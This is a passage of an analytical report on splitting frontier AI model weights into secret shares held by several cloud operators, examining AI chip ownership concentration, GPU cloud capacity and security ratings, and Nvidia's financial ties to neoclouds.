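SpaceX bought xAI, which had been the only major independent AI developer to own most of the chips it used. Other developers are starting to buy their own chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and its supplier planned to deliver a gigawatt's worth during 2026. A gigawatt's worth is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Parekh (2026) reports in *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* that OpenAI now plans to buy TPUs too.

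The Chinese companies' 5% covers official purchases only, and Epoch doesn't divide it among them. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as their main source of computing power. A separate estimate puts smuggled Nvidia chips at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese buyers obtained officially from Nvidia. This fits what Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) found in *The Epoch Brief*, that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. The smuggled chips are probably part of the "everyone else" row, because Epoch assumes that none came from the largest buyers. Excluding them leaves 1.7 to 3.0 million H100-equivalents for the row's remaining owners.

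Neoclouds may own most of that. There are at least dozens of them. Many of those outside the United States are part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments promote and companies usually own. These projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

Most neoclouds are small. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing power, those 15 own fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each on average. Each operator might need 84,000 recent chips for a public service, or about 210,000 H100-equivalents using Epoch's ratio for a large data centre in Texas. That is a quarter of CoreWeave's fleet and 4% of Google's, but nearly four times the 57,000 limit on the smaller neoclouds' average. The 72 chips for a single copy equal about 180 H100-equivalents.

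### The effective number of owners

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the owners' shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If four companies own a quarter each, *H* is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one owns 70% and three own 10% each, *H* is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. The effective number of owners, 1 ÷ *H*, is the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same *H*. It is 4 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

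Using the shares in the table, the five hyperscalers contribute

0.25² + 0.17² + 0.125² + 0.115² + 0.05² = 0.1228.

CoreWeave, SpaceX and Tesla add 0.0026, bringing the total to 0.1253. The Chinese companies and everyone else hold the remaining 21%, and the result depends on how many owners share that 21%.

| Assumption about the remaining 21% | *H* | Effective number of owners |
|---|---|---|
| Very many tiny owners | 0.125 | 8.0 |
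| Owners the size of CoreWeave | 0.134 | 7.4 |
| One Chinese owner and one other owner | 0.155 | 6.5 |

The last assumption is unrealistic, since Epoch thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. The effective number is therefore between about 7.4 and 8.0. Uncertainty about Google matters just as much, because the 8.0 could be anywhere from 7.5 to 8.6 across Epoch's range for Google's TPUs.

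The effective number of operators, 8.0, reflects how the world's chips are divided among them, not how many a model owner can choose from. An operator with 1% of the chips can hold a share of the weights as well as Google can, provided it has enough machines. If Google doubled its fleet and nobody else bought any chips, the effective number would fall to 5.0, but the same companies could still hold shares.

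The index also takes the list of owners as given. If Microsoft bought CoreWeave, someone would have to add their shares before squaring them, and the effective number would drop to 7.2. The index wouldn't change if CoreWeave only depended on Microsoft for most of its income, or if both owed money to the same lender. It also omits Nvidia's investments in neoclouds. Counting unaffiliated operators requires information about contracts and finance that market shares don't include.

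### Nvidia's sales to other buyers

Nvidia's recent sales look much less concentrated than the chip ownership shown in the table. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale", which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and a group for everyone else, including neoclouds and industrial companies. The figures up to July 2026 come from Nvidia's revised quarterly series, and those for the latest quarter come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing.

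| Period | Hyperscale | Other buyers | Other buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $59.9 billion | $55.3 billion | 48% |
| Year to January 2026 | $123.8 billion | $70.0 billion | 36% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

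Nvidia has moved the boundary between the two groups. It first reported that other buyers made up 46% of sales in the quarter to January 2026, then revised their share to 32% without changing total revenue. Epoch relied on Nvidia's earlier description of that quarter when it assigned 53% of sales to the five hyperscalers. Epoch's 71% figure is probably too low if the $8.4 billion that Nvidia reclassified came from those five companies, but it stands if the revenue came from other internet companies.

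Hyperscalers own 71% of AI computing power, yet other buyers can account for 44% of Nvidia's sales. This is mainly because Nvidia's accounts don't include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google has almost 4 million H100-equivalents of its own chips. Amazon probably has about a million, since one campus in Indiana has 500,000 and Nvidia supplied more than half of Amazon's total of 2.5 million. Without those 5 million, the hyperscalers' total falls from 14.2 million to 9.2 million, which is 61% of the other 15 million in the world. Other owners therefore have 39% of the chips that Nvidia and its competitors sell on the open market, but only 29% of all AI computing power.

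Hyperscalers also spend heavily on things other than Nvidia's products. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculates that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue equalled 26.8 cents for each dollar of that spending, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Much of the rest goes on buildings and power equipment, but some pays for the operators' own chips.

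The other difference is timing, since ownership reflects several years of purchases and quarterly sales reflect three months. If hyperscalers' own chips again made up a quarter of the computing power sold in 2026, and hyperscalers bought 50–56% of the rest, they would have received 63–67% of the year's total. Their share of the whole stock would have fallen from 71% to between 65% and 70%. Anthropic's purchases of TPUs would lower that share a little further.

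### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while the AI labs inside Google and Meta use only part of those companies' chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much chip capacity five leading labs were using in December 2025 for research, training and answering users.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
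|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable, because the company disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because their parent companies also use chips to rank posts and choose advertisements, and Google rents many out. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes some business use of Gemini.

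Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation. The owners of the remaining chips could in principle have used some of them to hold weight shares, but not every owner rents out chips. Meta, for example, has 2.3 million H100-equivalents but, as of early 2026, no cloud division. It would have to start a new line of business to become an operator, and most of its likely customers would be competitors.

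Even Microsoft resells some capacity that it gets from neoclouds, so a share placed with Microsoft could end up on the machines of a neocloud that already holds another share.

SpaceX still operates Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but it has agreed to rent all of it and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic would have to give up some of that capacity before SpaceX could use it to hold another developer's weights. Customers have also reserved much of the neoclouds' capacity. The labs' demand is growing faster than supply. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

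## Which GPU clouds are capable of holding a share

Counting companies instead of chips makes operators look plentiful. In November 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 GPU clouds, companies that rent out AI chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs). By September 2026 it was tracking 323. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 GPU clouds, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77. An owner would need at most seven operators to withstand collusion among any three companies.

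But most of the companies on the list are very small. The 84 that SemiAnalysis rated in 2025 made up 95% of the market by volume, so the other 125 averaged 0.04% each. The list also includes brokers and software platforms, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. The market-research report *Strategic Intelligence* counts more than 100 neoclouds worldwide, but only 10 to 15 that operate at a meaningful scale in the United States.

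### How SemiAnalysis rates providers

ClusterMAX is a buyer's guide that compares providers in ten areas: security, lifecycle (how easily a customer can start, expand and leave), job-scheduling software, storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, price, partnerships and availability. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* explains that the evidence comes from hands-on tests, providers' documents and customers. The firm had interviewed more than 140 customers by November 2025 and well over 200 by September 2026.

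Each test for the 2025 ratings lasted about five days. Engineers timed simple jobs, such as installing the AI software library PyTorch, which took about 3 seconds at the best providers and 41 at one of the weaker ones. They also trained a model across several machines and checked that the chips exchanged data at full speed. Providers knew the criteria in advance, and some installed the required software for the first time about a week before handing over a cluster. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that in 2026 the firm tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and checked others more lightly. Many of the 77 reviews therefore rest on less evidence.

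SemiAnalysis recommends only providers with a medal, from Platinum down to Bronze. The 2025 column below follows SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* web page, which lists 85 companies, one more than the article.

| Rating | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 1 | 2 |
| Gold, Silver or Bronze | 36 | 17 |
| Participation Ribbon (does the bare minimum) | not used | 15 |
| Lower, or not available to test | 48 | 43 |

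SemiAnalysis now rates CoreWeave and Nebius Platinum, Oracle and Google Cloud Gold, and Microsoft's Azure, Lambda, Firmus, TensorWave and GMI Silver. Crusoe has Bronze. The number of medals fell from 37 to 19, partly because SemiAnalysis raised its standards, so the companies that lost theirs may be no worse than before.

A good rating is useful evidence of reliability. Reliability matters more when an owner splits the weights, because all the operators normally have to be working at once. CoreWeave and Oracle have begun to guarantee that a rack will work 99% of the time, while some contracts promise only 95%. If racks fail independently and nobody has a spare, three operators at 99% each are all working 97% of the time, which means about 21 hours of downtime a month. At 95% each, they are all working 86% of the time, or more than four days of downtime a month.

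The ratings are much less useful for judging who has the hardware. SemiAnalysis rates managed clusters, where the provider installs and maintains the software, but an owner splitting weights would bring its own software and mainly need bare machines. IREN, a former bitcoin miner, was rated "Underperforming" in 2025 even though it had a contract to supply Microsoft with 200 megawatts of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Nscale, which also has a large Microsoft contract, was rated "Unavailable", the label for companies SemiAnalysis couldn't test.

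The tests also don't cover a fast private link to a competitor's site or arithmetic on shares. Providers score better on the partnerships criterion if Nvidia or AMD has invested in them, though such investment could make them less independent of other share holders.

### Brands that run on the same machines

Some GPU clouds run few or no machines of their own. Brokers and marketplaces find chips for customers and take a commission. Inference services charge for a model's answers, often running the model on rented machines. Several brands can therefore rely on machines run by the same operator.

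Lightning.ai and Qubrid both earned Bronze medals in 2025, but both resold chips in Amazon's data centres, so an owner who gave one share to each could have given both to Amazon. Shadeform and Verda also had Bronze medals. Nvidia's Brev, a website for renting chips, offered Verda's machines, apparently through Shadeform's software, so all three brands led to the same hardware. SemiAnalysis notes in its review of Nebius that the company's machines also appear on various marketplaces.

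Two companies may also run a site together. For example, ChronoScale and STN have agreed to run a campus in Odessa, Texas, for an unnamed AI lab (Sean, 2026, *ChronoScale's $7.5B Odessa deal*). Separate contracts with the two companies could put two shares on that campus.

Shared landlords are harder to spot. Fluidstack runs machines for customers almost entirely in other companies' data centres, including one in Buffalo, New York, owned by the bitcoin miner TeraWulf. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) mentions that Core42, an Emirati company, has 70 megawatts of AMD chips in Buffalo, also through TeraWulf. Fluidstack and Core42 would count as two operators, but TeraWulf's staff could have physical access to both companies' machines.

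SemiAnalysis looks for resellers by checking who owns a machine's internet address. In tests of smaller providers, the owner was often Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. The check is easy, but it can miss a reseller that uses its own addresses. It also doesn't stop a provider from later moving a customer to another company's machines. A model's owner would want each contract to name the building and the company that runs the machines, and to forbid moving the share without permission.

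Inference services are especially likely to use other companies' hardware. They can use cheap spare capacity at lower-rated clouds because, if one machine fails, they can resend the request to another. During the 2026 security tests, Nanos and colleagues found a prominent inference service running on another provider's systems. Together, which sells both inference and whole clusters, uses a broad mix of data-centre partners, and several neoclouds told SemiAnalysis that Together was one of their biggest customers.

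SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* also describes clusters, such as Andromeda, that investors set up for companies they fund. An outside owner couldn't normally rent one.

Judging by what the companies sell, about 15 to 20 of the 85 in the 2025 ratings were mainly marketplaces, brokers or other resellers. If the proportion was the same among the 77 reviewed in 2026, about 60 of them run their own machines. SemiAnalysis hasn't published enough about the other 246 companies it tracks for a similar estimate, but resellers are probably more common among them, since starting a marketplace costs much less than buying chips.

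### Providers with enough chips for one copy

In the three-server design, each operator needs about 20 TB of chip memory, or one GB300 rack, for a single copy of a trillion-parameter model. CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Crusoe and Bitdeer already run GB300 or slightly older GB200 racks. IREN, Nscale, Lambda, Firmus and ChronoScale have announced contracts or plans for enough recent chips. That makes 12 companies with public evidence of existing or planned capacity, before removing any that depend on one another.

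The true number is probably higher, because an operator needs memory more than a particular rack. Nine ordinary servers, each with eight 288 GB chips, have as much memory as one rack. An operator could also use 250 of Nvidia's older 80 GB H100s, in 32 servers. The H100s would be slower, and the operator would have to link the servers with a fast network, but several mid-sized neoclouds have thousands of H100s.

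Private companies rarely publish how many chips they have, and the ClusterMAX tests don't show this either, because SemiAnalysis needs only four servers for its full test, or 32 chips if each server has eight. So the number of providers able to hold one copy is between 12 and about 60. For a five-trillion-parameter model, which needs five racks per operator, the upper figure would be lower, but nobody has published the data needed to work out by how much.

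### Providers with enough chips for a public service

Far fewer companies could run a service for 10 million people, which might take 84,000 recent chips per operator. Cloud companies often disclose electrical power instead of chip counts, so we need to convert chips to megawatts. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* reports that Nscale planned about 104,000 GB300 chips at a site in Ward County, Texas, and that a later amendment raised its lease from 234 to 323 megawatts. If the chips were meant to fit in the original 234 megawatts, each uses about 2.25 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, 84,000 chips need 189 megawatts.

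| Provider | Disclosed power | Compared with 189 MW | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, all sites | 1,700 MW | 9.0 times | Running, with chips of various ages |
| Nscale, Ward County | 234 MW | 1.2 times | For Microsoft, in phases from late 2026 |
| IREN, Childress, Texas | 200 MW | 1.1 times | For Microsoft |
| Core42, Buffalo | 70 MW | 0.4 times | Older AMD chips |
| ChronoScale and STN, Odessa | 65 MW | 0.3 times | For one AI lab, chip financing not closed |

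The CoreWeave figure comes from *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power* (Sean, 2026), which also reports that the company has contracts for 4.6 gigawatts in total. Announced capacity can therefore be nearly three times what a company can use today. Crusoe claims a footprint of 3.4 gigawatts, but that includes sites it builds for other companies. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle uses for OpenAI, for example, Crusoe is closer to a landlord than an operator.

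Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle each owned at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well above the 210,000 that the service would need. These four and CoreWeave clearly have enough chips and rent them out. Nscale and IREN could join them once their sites are finished, and Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe may also be large enough, which would bring the total to about ten. Meta and SpaceX have enough chips too, but neither has much capacity to offer new customers.

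These numbers depend heavily on how much the protocol slows the model. A slowdown factor of 10, instead of the 73 assumed above, would cut the need to 12,000 chips, or 27 megawatts. Every site in the table has that much power, and perhaps 15 to 25 companies worldwide could provide it. A factor of 1,000 would require about 3 million H100-equivalents per operator. Only Google and Microsoft owned that many at the end of 2025, and neither could have spared them.

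Few of these chips are available. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that GPU supply had "gone to zero". Operators also need to be within about 50 km of one another to keep the round-trip delay below half a millisecond. Of the five entries in the table, only the Odessa and Ward County sites are in neighbouring counties. Childress is about 350 km from Odessa.

### Security against a capable state

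An operator also has to keep its share from thieves. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in a routine operation |
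| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation |

Frontier weights are an obvious target for a state, so an owner might want every host to reach RAND's security level 4. No GPU cloud appears to have published evidence that it does. Providers usually publish certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which involve an outside auditor reviewing the company's security procedures. SemiAnalysis requires one but calls it the lowest bar for a company that handles valuable models. Microsoft's work for government agencies and defence contractors suggests stronger security, but that work isn't a public test against RAND's levels.

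Public evidence of weakness also comes from the 2026 tests, in which Nanos and colleagues used only publicly known flaws and configuration errors, with help from ordinary AI models. At some providers they could read other customers' data, and at one they showed that a customer could run programs on another customer's machines. The exposed information concerned banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency, among others. The providers fixed the problems, but a state attacker would have more time, more people and flaws that nobody else knows about.

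These results don't apply directly to a frontier lab, because most of the problems arose where customers shared machines or networks. Frontier labs rent whole machines, treat the provider's network as hostile and generally give the provider only read-only access to its own systems. An owner splitting weights could do the same. But the operators would have to administer the machines separately so that one set of stolen credentials couldn't open every share, and the shares' safety would then depend again on the operators' security.

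No host qualifies if an owner insists on public proof of level 4. An owner that accepts an ordinary audit and a satisfactory commercial review can start from the 19 companies with medals, and perhaps add large suppliers of bare machines, such as IREN, after inspecting them itself.

### Whether splitting allows weaker hosts

A thief needs more than one share, so each host can be somewhat less secure than a single host with all the weights. Suppose that an attacker has the same chance of breaking into each host during the model's useful life, and that success at one host doesn't help at another. The chance of losing the weights is then:

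| Chance of a break-in at each host | One host with all the weights | Both of two | Any two of three | Any three of five | All three of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 10% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 65% | 68% | 22% |

If *p* is the chance that an attacker breaks into each host, the chance of losing at least two of three shares is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An owner who would accept a 5% risk at a single host gets the same overall risk from three hosts at 13.5% each, or from two hosts at 22% each if the attacker must break into both. Splitting therefore allows a lower security standard at each host, but not an arbitrarily low one. Above 50% per host, the three-host design is worse than a single host, because the attacker has three targets and needs only two of them. A determined state could well have better than even odds against a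 weak neocloud.

The attacker could copy one share this year and another next year, since both stay valid as long as the weights don't change. The operators can prevent this by refreshing the shares. If operator A adds 150 to its share of 614 and operator B subtracts 150 from its 423, the new shares are 764 and 273, which still give 37. Someone who had stolen A's old 614 and then took B's new 273 would get 887, which is useless. The operators would have to do this for every weight, with a fresh random number each time, and erase the old shares and any backups.

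Break-ins are also unlikely to be independent, because many hosts use the same software. Suppose each host's risk is still 20%, but this includes a 5% chance that a single flaw exposes all of them. With three shares, the chance of losing all of them rises from 0.8% to 5.4%, and adding more hosts can't bring it below 5%. In 2025 SemiAnalysis found that a known flaw in an Nvidia program was still exploitable at more than a dozen providers. Voltage Park, GCORE and the Vietnamese company FPT all schedule customers' jobs with software from Nebius, so a serious flaw in it could affect all four providers. An owner could install different software at each host, but nearly all of them would still depend on Nvidia's drivers and firmware. Avoiding that would mean placing at least some shares on Google's TPUs, Amazon's own chips or AMD's, which far fewer companies can offer.

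## Nvidia's financial ties to GPU clouds

Nvidia also finances many of the companies that run its chips. It owns shares in several neoclouds, guarantees some of their rent, promises to buy capacity they can't sell, and rents chips from cloud companies for its own research. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for companies that widen the market for its chips. An owner could place shares of a model's weights with three competing neoclouds that all need Nvidia's help to pay for their next building.

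### What the $164.5 billion covers

Dina (2026), in *Huang*, gives The Information's totals, which come from Nvidia's filings up to the quarter that ended in July 2026. Nvidia had made up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres. It had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies. Nvidia (2026) lists the parts of the larger figure in its quarterly report:

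| Commitment | Maximum | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of rent and power payments at a campus in Ohio | $105 billion | OpenAI, the tenant |
| Promises to buy capacity | $36 billion | AI clouds |
| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20 billion | Unnamed third parties |
| Guarantees of rent | $3.5 billion | AI clouds |

Nearly two-thirds of the total supports one AI lab. Only $39.5 billion, or 24%, clearly supports AI clouds, although some of the $20 billion in leases may also go to them. Nvidia's notes on these commitments don't name the clouds, so outsiders can't tell how much supports each one.

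The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a larger figure, which matches the sum of all the future commitments that Nvidia disclosed for July. More than half of that sum, $279 billion, is for memory, manufacturing and other supplies that Nvidia has agreed to buy for its own products, not for guarantees of anyone's debts. The supply figure had risen to $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer.

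### Why a maximum commitment is not money spent

The maximum is what Nvidia would pay if everything went wrong, and it may end up paying nothing.

Suppose Nvidia promises to buy up to $100 million of a cloud's capacity each year. If other customers rent $70 million of it, Nvidia pays for the remaining $30 million and can use those chips for its own research. If other customers rent all of it, Nvidia pays nothing. The cloud can also take capacity back from Nvidia whenever someone else offers a better price. The promise still helps the cloud borrow, because a bank will lend more readily against $100 million of guaranteed income than against a forecast.

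Nvidia could afford even the worst case. The $36 billion is spread over many years, with at most $8 billion due in any year up to early 2031. Nvidia's net income in the July quarter alone was $59.7 billion.

Nvidia pays out on the rent guarantees only if a cloud company defaults. Its exposure shrinks as the companies pay their rent over terms of five to seven years. They have put $712 million in escrow to cover part of any loss, which leaves about $2.8 billion at risk. Nvidia values the guarantees as financial contracts and considers that value too small to matter.

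None of Nvidia's $105 billion in guarantees for the Ohio campus is in force yet. Nvidia signed them in August 2026, but each generally starts with the lease for its phase of construction, and Nvidia expects the first of nine phases in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, said the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia therefore owes nothing if the project stalls before then. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

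### What each tie gives Nvidia

**Shares.** A minority shareholder can vote at shareholders' meetings and gains if the company does well. Shares in a public company don't come with access to its machines or its customers' data. Private companies sometimes give large investors a board seat, a veto over major decisions or regular confidential reports. Nvidia may have such rights in some private neoclouds, but the terms aren't public. Nvidia also holds warrants, which give it the right to buy shares later at a fixed price but no vote until it does. In July 2026 it had warrants on $4.8 billion of shares in public companies it didn't name.

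**Guarantees.** Nvidia guarantees rent to help young companies lease buildings that landlords would otherwise refuse them. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* explains that many AI clouds and model makers are growing faster than their finances can support. In return, Nvidia mostly gets chip sales. The Ohio campus will also use only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that filling the campus once would bring in $150–200 billion, and it expects to fill it several times over the 20-year leases.

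Nvidia's **promises to buy unsold capacity** from GPU clouds also lead to sales, because the clouds buy Nvidia's systems to create the capacity. The promises give Nvidia a reason to care who a cloud's customers are, since if a customer goes bankrupt, Nvidia may have to pay for the capacity that customer was using.

**Revenue sharing.** Nvidia receives part of what some clouds earn from other customers, if the clouds meet certain criteria. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) lists a revenue threshold as one criterion. If Nvidia took 20% of revenue above a $400 million threshold, a cloud that earned $500 million would owe it $20 million. To check the amount, Nvidia would presumably need to see what the cloud charges and perhaps who its customers are. It might therefore learn that a company was holding a weight share, but not the share's contents.

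**Renting chips.** Nvidia has agreed to spend $29 billion on cloud services for its own research, including the development of its Nemotron models. This is separate from the $164.5 billion. The $8 billion due in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027 is more than CoreWeave earned from all its customers in 2025, so a neocloud could depend on Nvidia as a customer as well as a supplier. Renting also puts Nvidia's staff inside the same data centres as other customers' work. This brings them closer to a weight share than any shareholder gets, though a properly isolated cluster should keep them from reaching it.

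Nvidia decides who gets new chips first. In November 2026 its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was shipping at CoreWeave, Nebius, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia has invested in the first two, but the other three are hyperscalers that any supplier would want to serve early, so the list isn't good evidence that Nvidia favours companies it partly owns. Control over supply is probably still Nvidia's main source of influence over neoclouds, because a neocloud can look for another investor but would need years to move its software, staff and customers to another company's chips.

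### Ties to individual neoclouds

The amounts below are mostly what the companies announced when each deal was made. Nvidia may have bought or sold shares since then.

| Company | Nvidia's investment | Date | Other known ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $2 billion of shares, added to an earlier holding | January 2026 | Promise to buy unsold capacity until 2032, initially worth $6.3 billion; early supply |
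| Nebius | $2 billion | March 2026 | Early supply |
| IREN | Right to buy up to $2.1 billion of shares | May 2026 | None found |
| Nscale | About $0.7 billion | September 2025 | None found |
| Lambda | Part of a $480 million funding round | February 2025 | Reported deal for Nvidia to rent back about $1.5 billion of chips |
| Crusoe | Part of a $1.4 billion funding round | October 2025 | None found |
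| Firmus | Existing investor, amount unclear | Talks on investing more, October 2026 | None found |

The first four amounts add up to about $6.8 billion. If The Information counted the same deals in its total of more than $7 billion, Nvidia's investments in the other three are probably small by comparison.

CoreWeave is the best documented case. Nvidia already owned about 24 million shares and bought about 23 million more at $87.20 each, which gave it roughly a tenth of the company. Press estimates differ, and the percentage depends partly on which classes of shares are counted. Nvidia has a smaller percentage of the votes, because the founders hold shares with ten votes each. It can't choose CoreWeave's management or give orders to its staff.

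Firmus may be easier to influence, even if Nvidia has invested much less in it. The Australian company tried to raise up to $5.5 billion on the stock market in October 2026, at a valuation of about $30 billion, but withdrew the offering when too few investors were interested. Dina reports that Nvidia was then discussing an investment of several hundred million dollars. If Firmus has no other source of money, it has a strong reason to do what Nvidia asks, whatever percentage Nvidia owns.

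An existing guarantee gives Nvidia limited power over a cloud, since Nvidia normally can't withdraw it just because the cloud refuses a favour. Its influence comes mainly from future guarantees, investments and chip deliveries. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia has also joined with large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion in outside capital for AI infrastructure, so it may have some say in who gets that money too.

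### Reports that Nvidia has used its influence

There is fairly good evidence that Nvidia has tried to influence how cloud companies run their businesses. In July 2026 it introduced the programme under which it promises to buy clouds' unsold capacity. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had put some of these deals on hold, which The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) also covered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relays the reasons: some partners resented Nvidia's attempts to influence their operations, and people inside Nvidia worried about antitrust investigations. Nvidia had reportedly told some clouds that they could rent its chips only to customers it approved.

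Nvidia denied pausing the programme, and a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that it was still in place and continued to evolve. Both this and the Journal's report could be true if Nvidia paused some deals but kept the programme going.

In November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to companies that aren't Chinese (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The US government was trying to limit Chinese companies' access to American chips through foreign clouds. Some of the clouds expected the rule to hurt their business (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). So Nvidia seems able to get many cloud companies to consider giving up income, and a government can put pressure on them through Nvidia without approaching each one.

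*'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026), which again draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes an October meeting at a conference in Berlin between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, and the heads of several neoclouds. Huang told them to make their customers pay upfront. According to people who heard the remarks, he said Nvidia didn't need the neoclouds and could give all the capacity to Elon Musk.

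That may have been partly a bluff. Dina also reports that Huang had told Nvidia's finance team that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more chip wafers and memory on order than it needed. That surplus would have made Nvidia need its smaller customers. But most neoclouds depend on Nvidia much more than it depends on any one of them.

Kress has since said that Nvidia will be more selective about whom it helps finance. This could reduce the number of clouds that depend on its money, but it could also make those that still need help more willing to do what Nvidia wants.

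All of these reports concern customers, prices and equipment. In none of them did Nvidia ask a cloud company for a customer's data.

### Could Nvidia obtain the weights?

This kind of pressure would lead to a stolen model only if Nvidia wanted the weights badly enough to risk its main business. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion, more than ten times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in roughly the same three months. Much of that revenue comes from companies that keep their most valuable secrets on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia isn't neutral about which labs succeed, since it develops its own models and has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, but stealing from one of them would still be very unlikely to be worth the risk.

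Nvidia would also need help from more operators than the threshold, *t*. Each operator that helped would be breaking its contract, and probably the law, and any that refused could tell the model's owner what Nvidia had asked for. If two operators each had an independent 20% chance of agreeing, Nvidia would get both shares 4% of the time, and at least one operator would refuse the other 96%. If both companies were about to run out of money, their answers would no longer be independent, and the chance that both agreed could be close to 20%.

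A request that looked innocent would be more likely to work. An operator with a faulty rack might let Nvidia's engineers connect to it to diagnose the fault, and three operators might do so in the same month without noticing anything odd. A government might also order Nvidia to help it get the shares and forbid the company to tell anyone. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

The table separates what is known from what is guesswork:

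| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nvidia owns shares in several possible share holders | Documented in company announcements |
| Nvidia guarantees rent and buys capacity from AI clouds | Documented in its filings, without the clouds' names |
| Nvidia has told many clouds at once to limit certain customers | Reported by the Financial Times |
| Nvidia has required its approval of clouds' customers | Reported by the Wall Street Journal |
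| Nvidia has board or veto rights in private neoclouds | Conjecture |
| Nvidia could press operators into handing over weight shares | Conjecture |

Nvidia may not need the operators' agreement, because a malicious update to its drivers or firmware could in principle copy the weight shares from every operator that installed it, including those, like Google and Microsoft, that don't need its money. For an owner who worries about Nvidia itself, the operators' use of its chips is therefore the first thing to examine. The financial ties matter more if the owner worries that Nvidia, or someone acting through it, could persuade several companies to cooperate.

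In both cases the owner doesn't have to avoid Nvidia completely. It only has to make sure that Nvidia can't reach more than *t* of the shares:

| Arrangement | Most operators that may depend on Nvidia | Fewest that must not |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers, honest majority | 1 | 2 |
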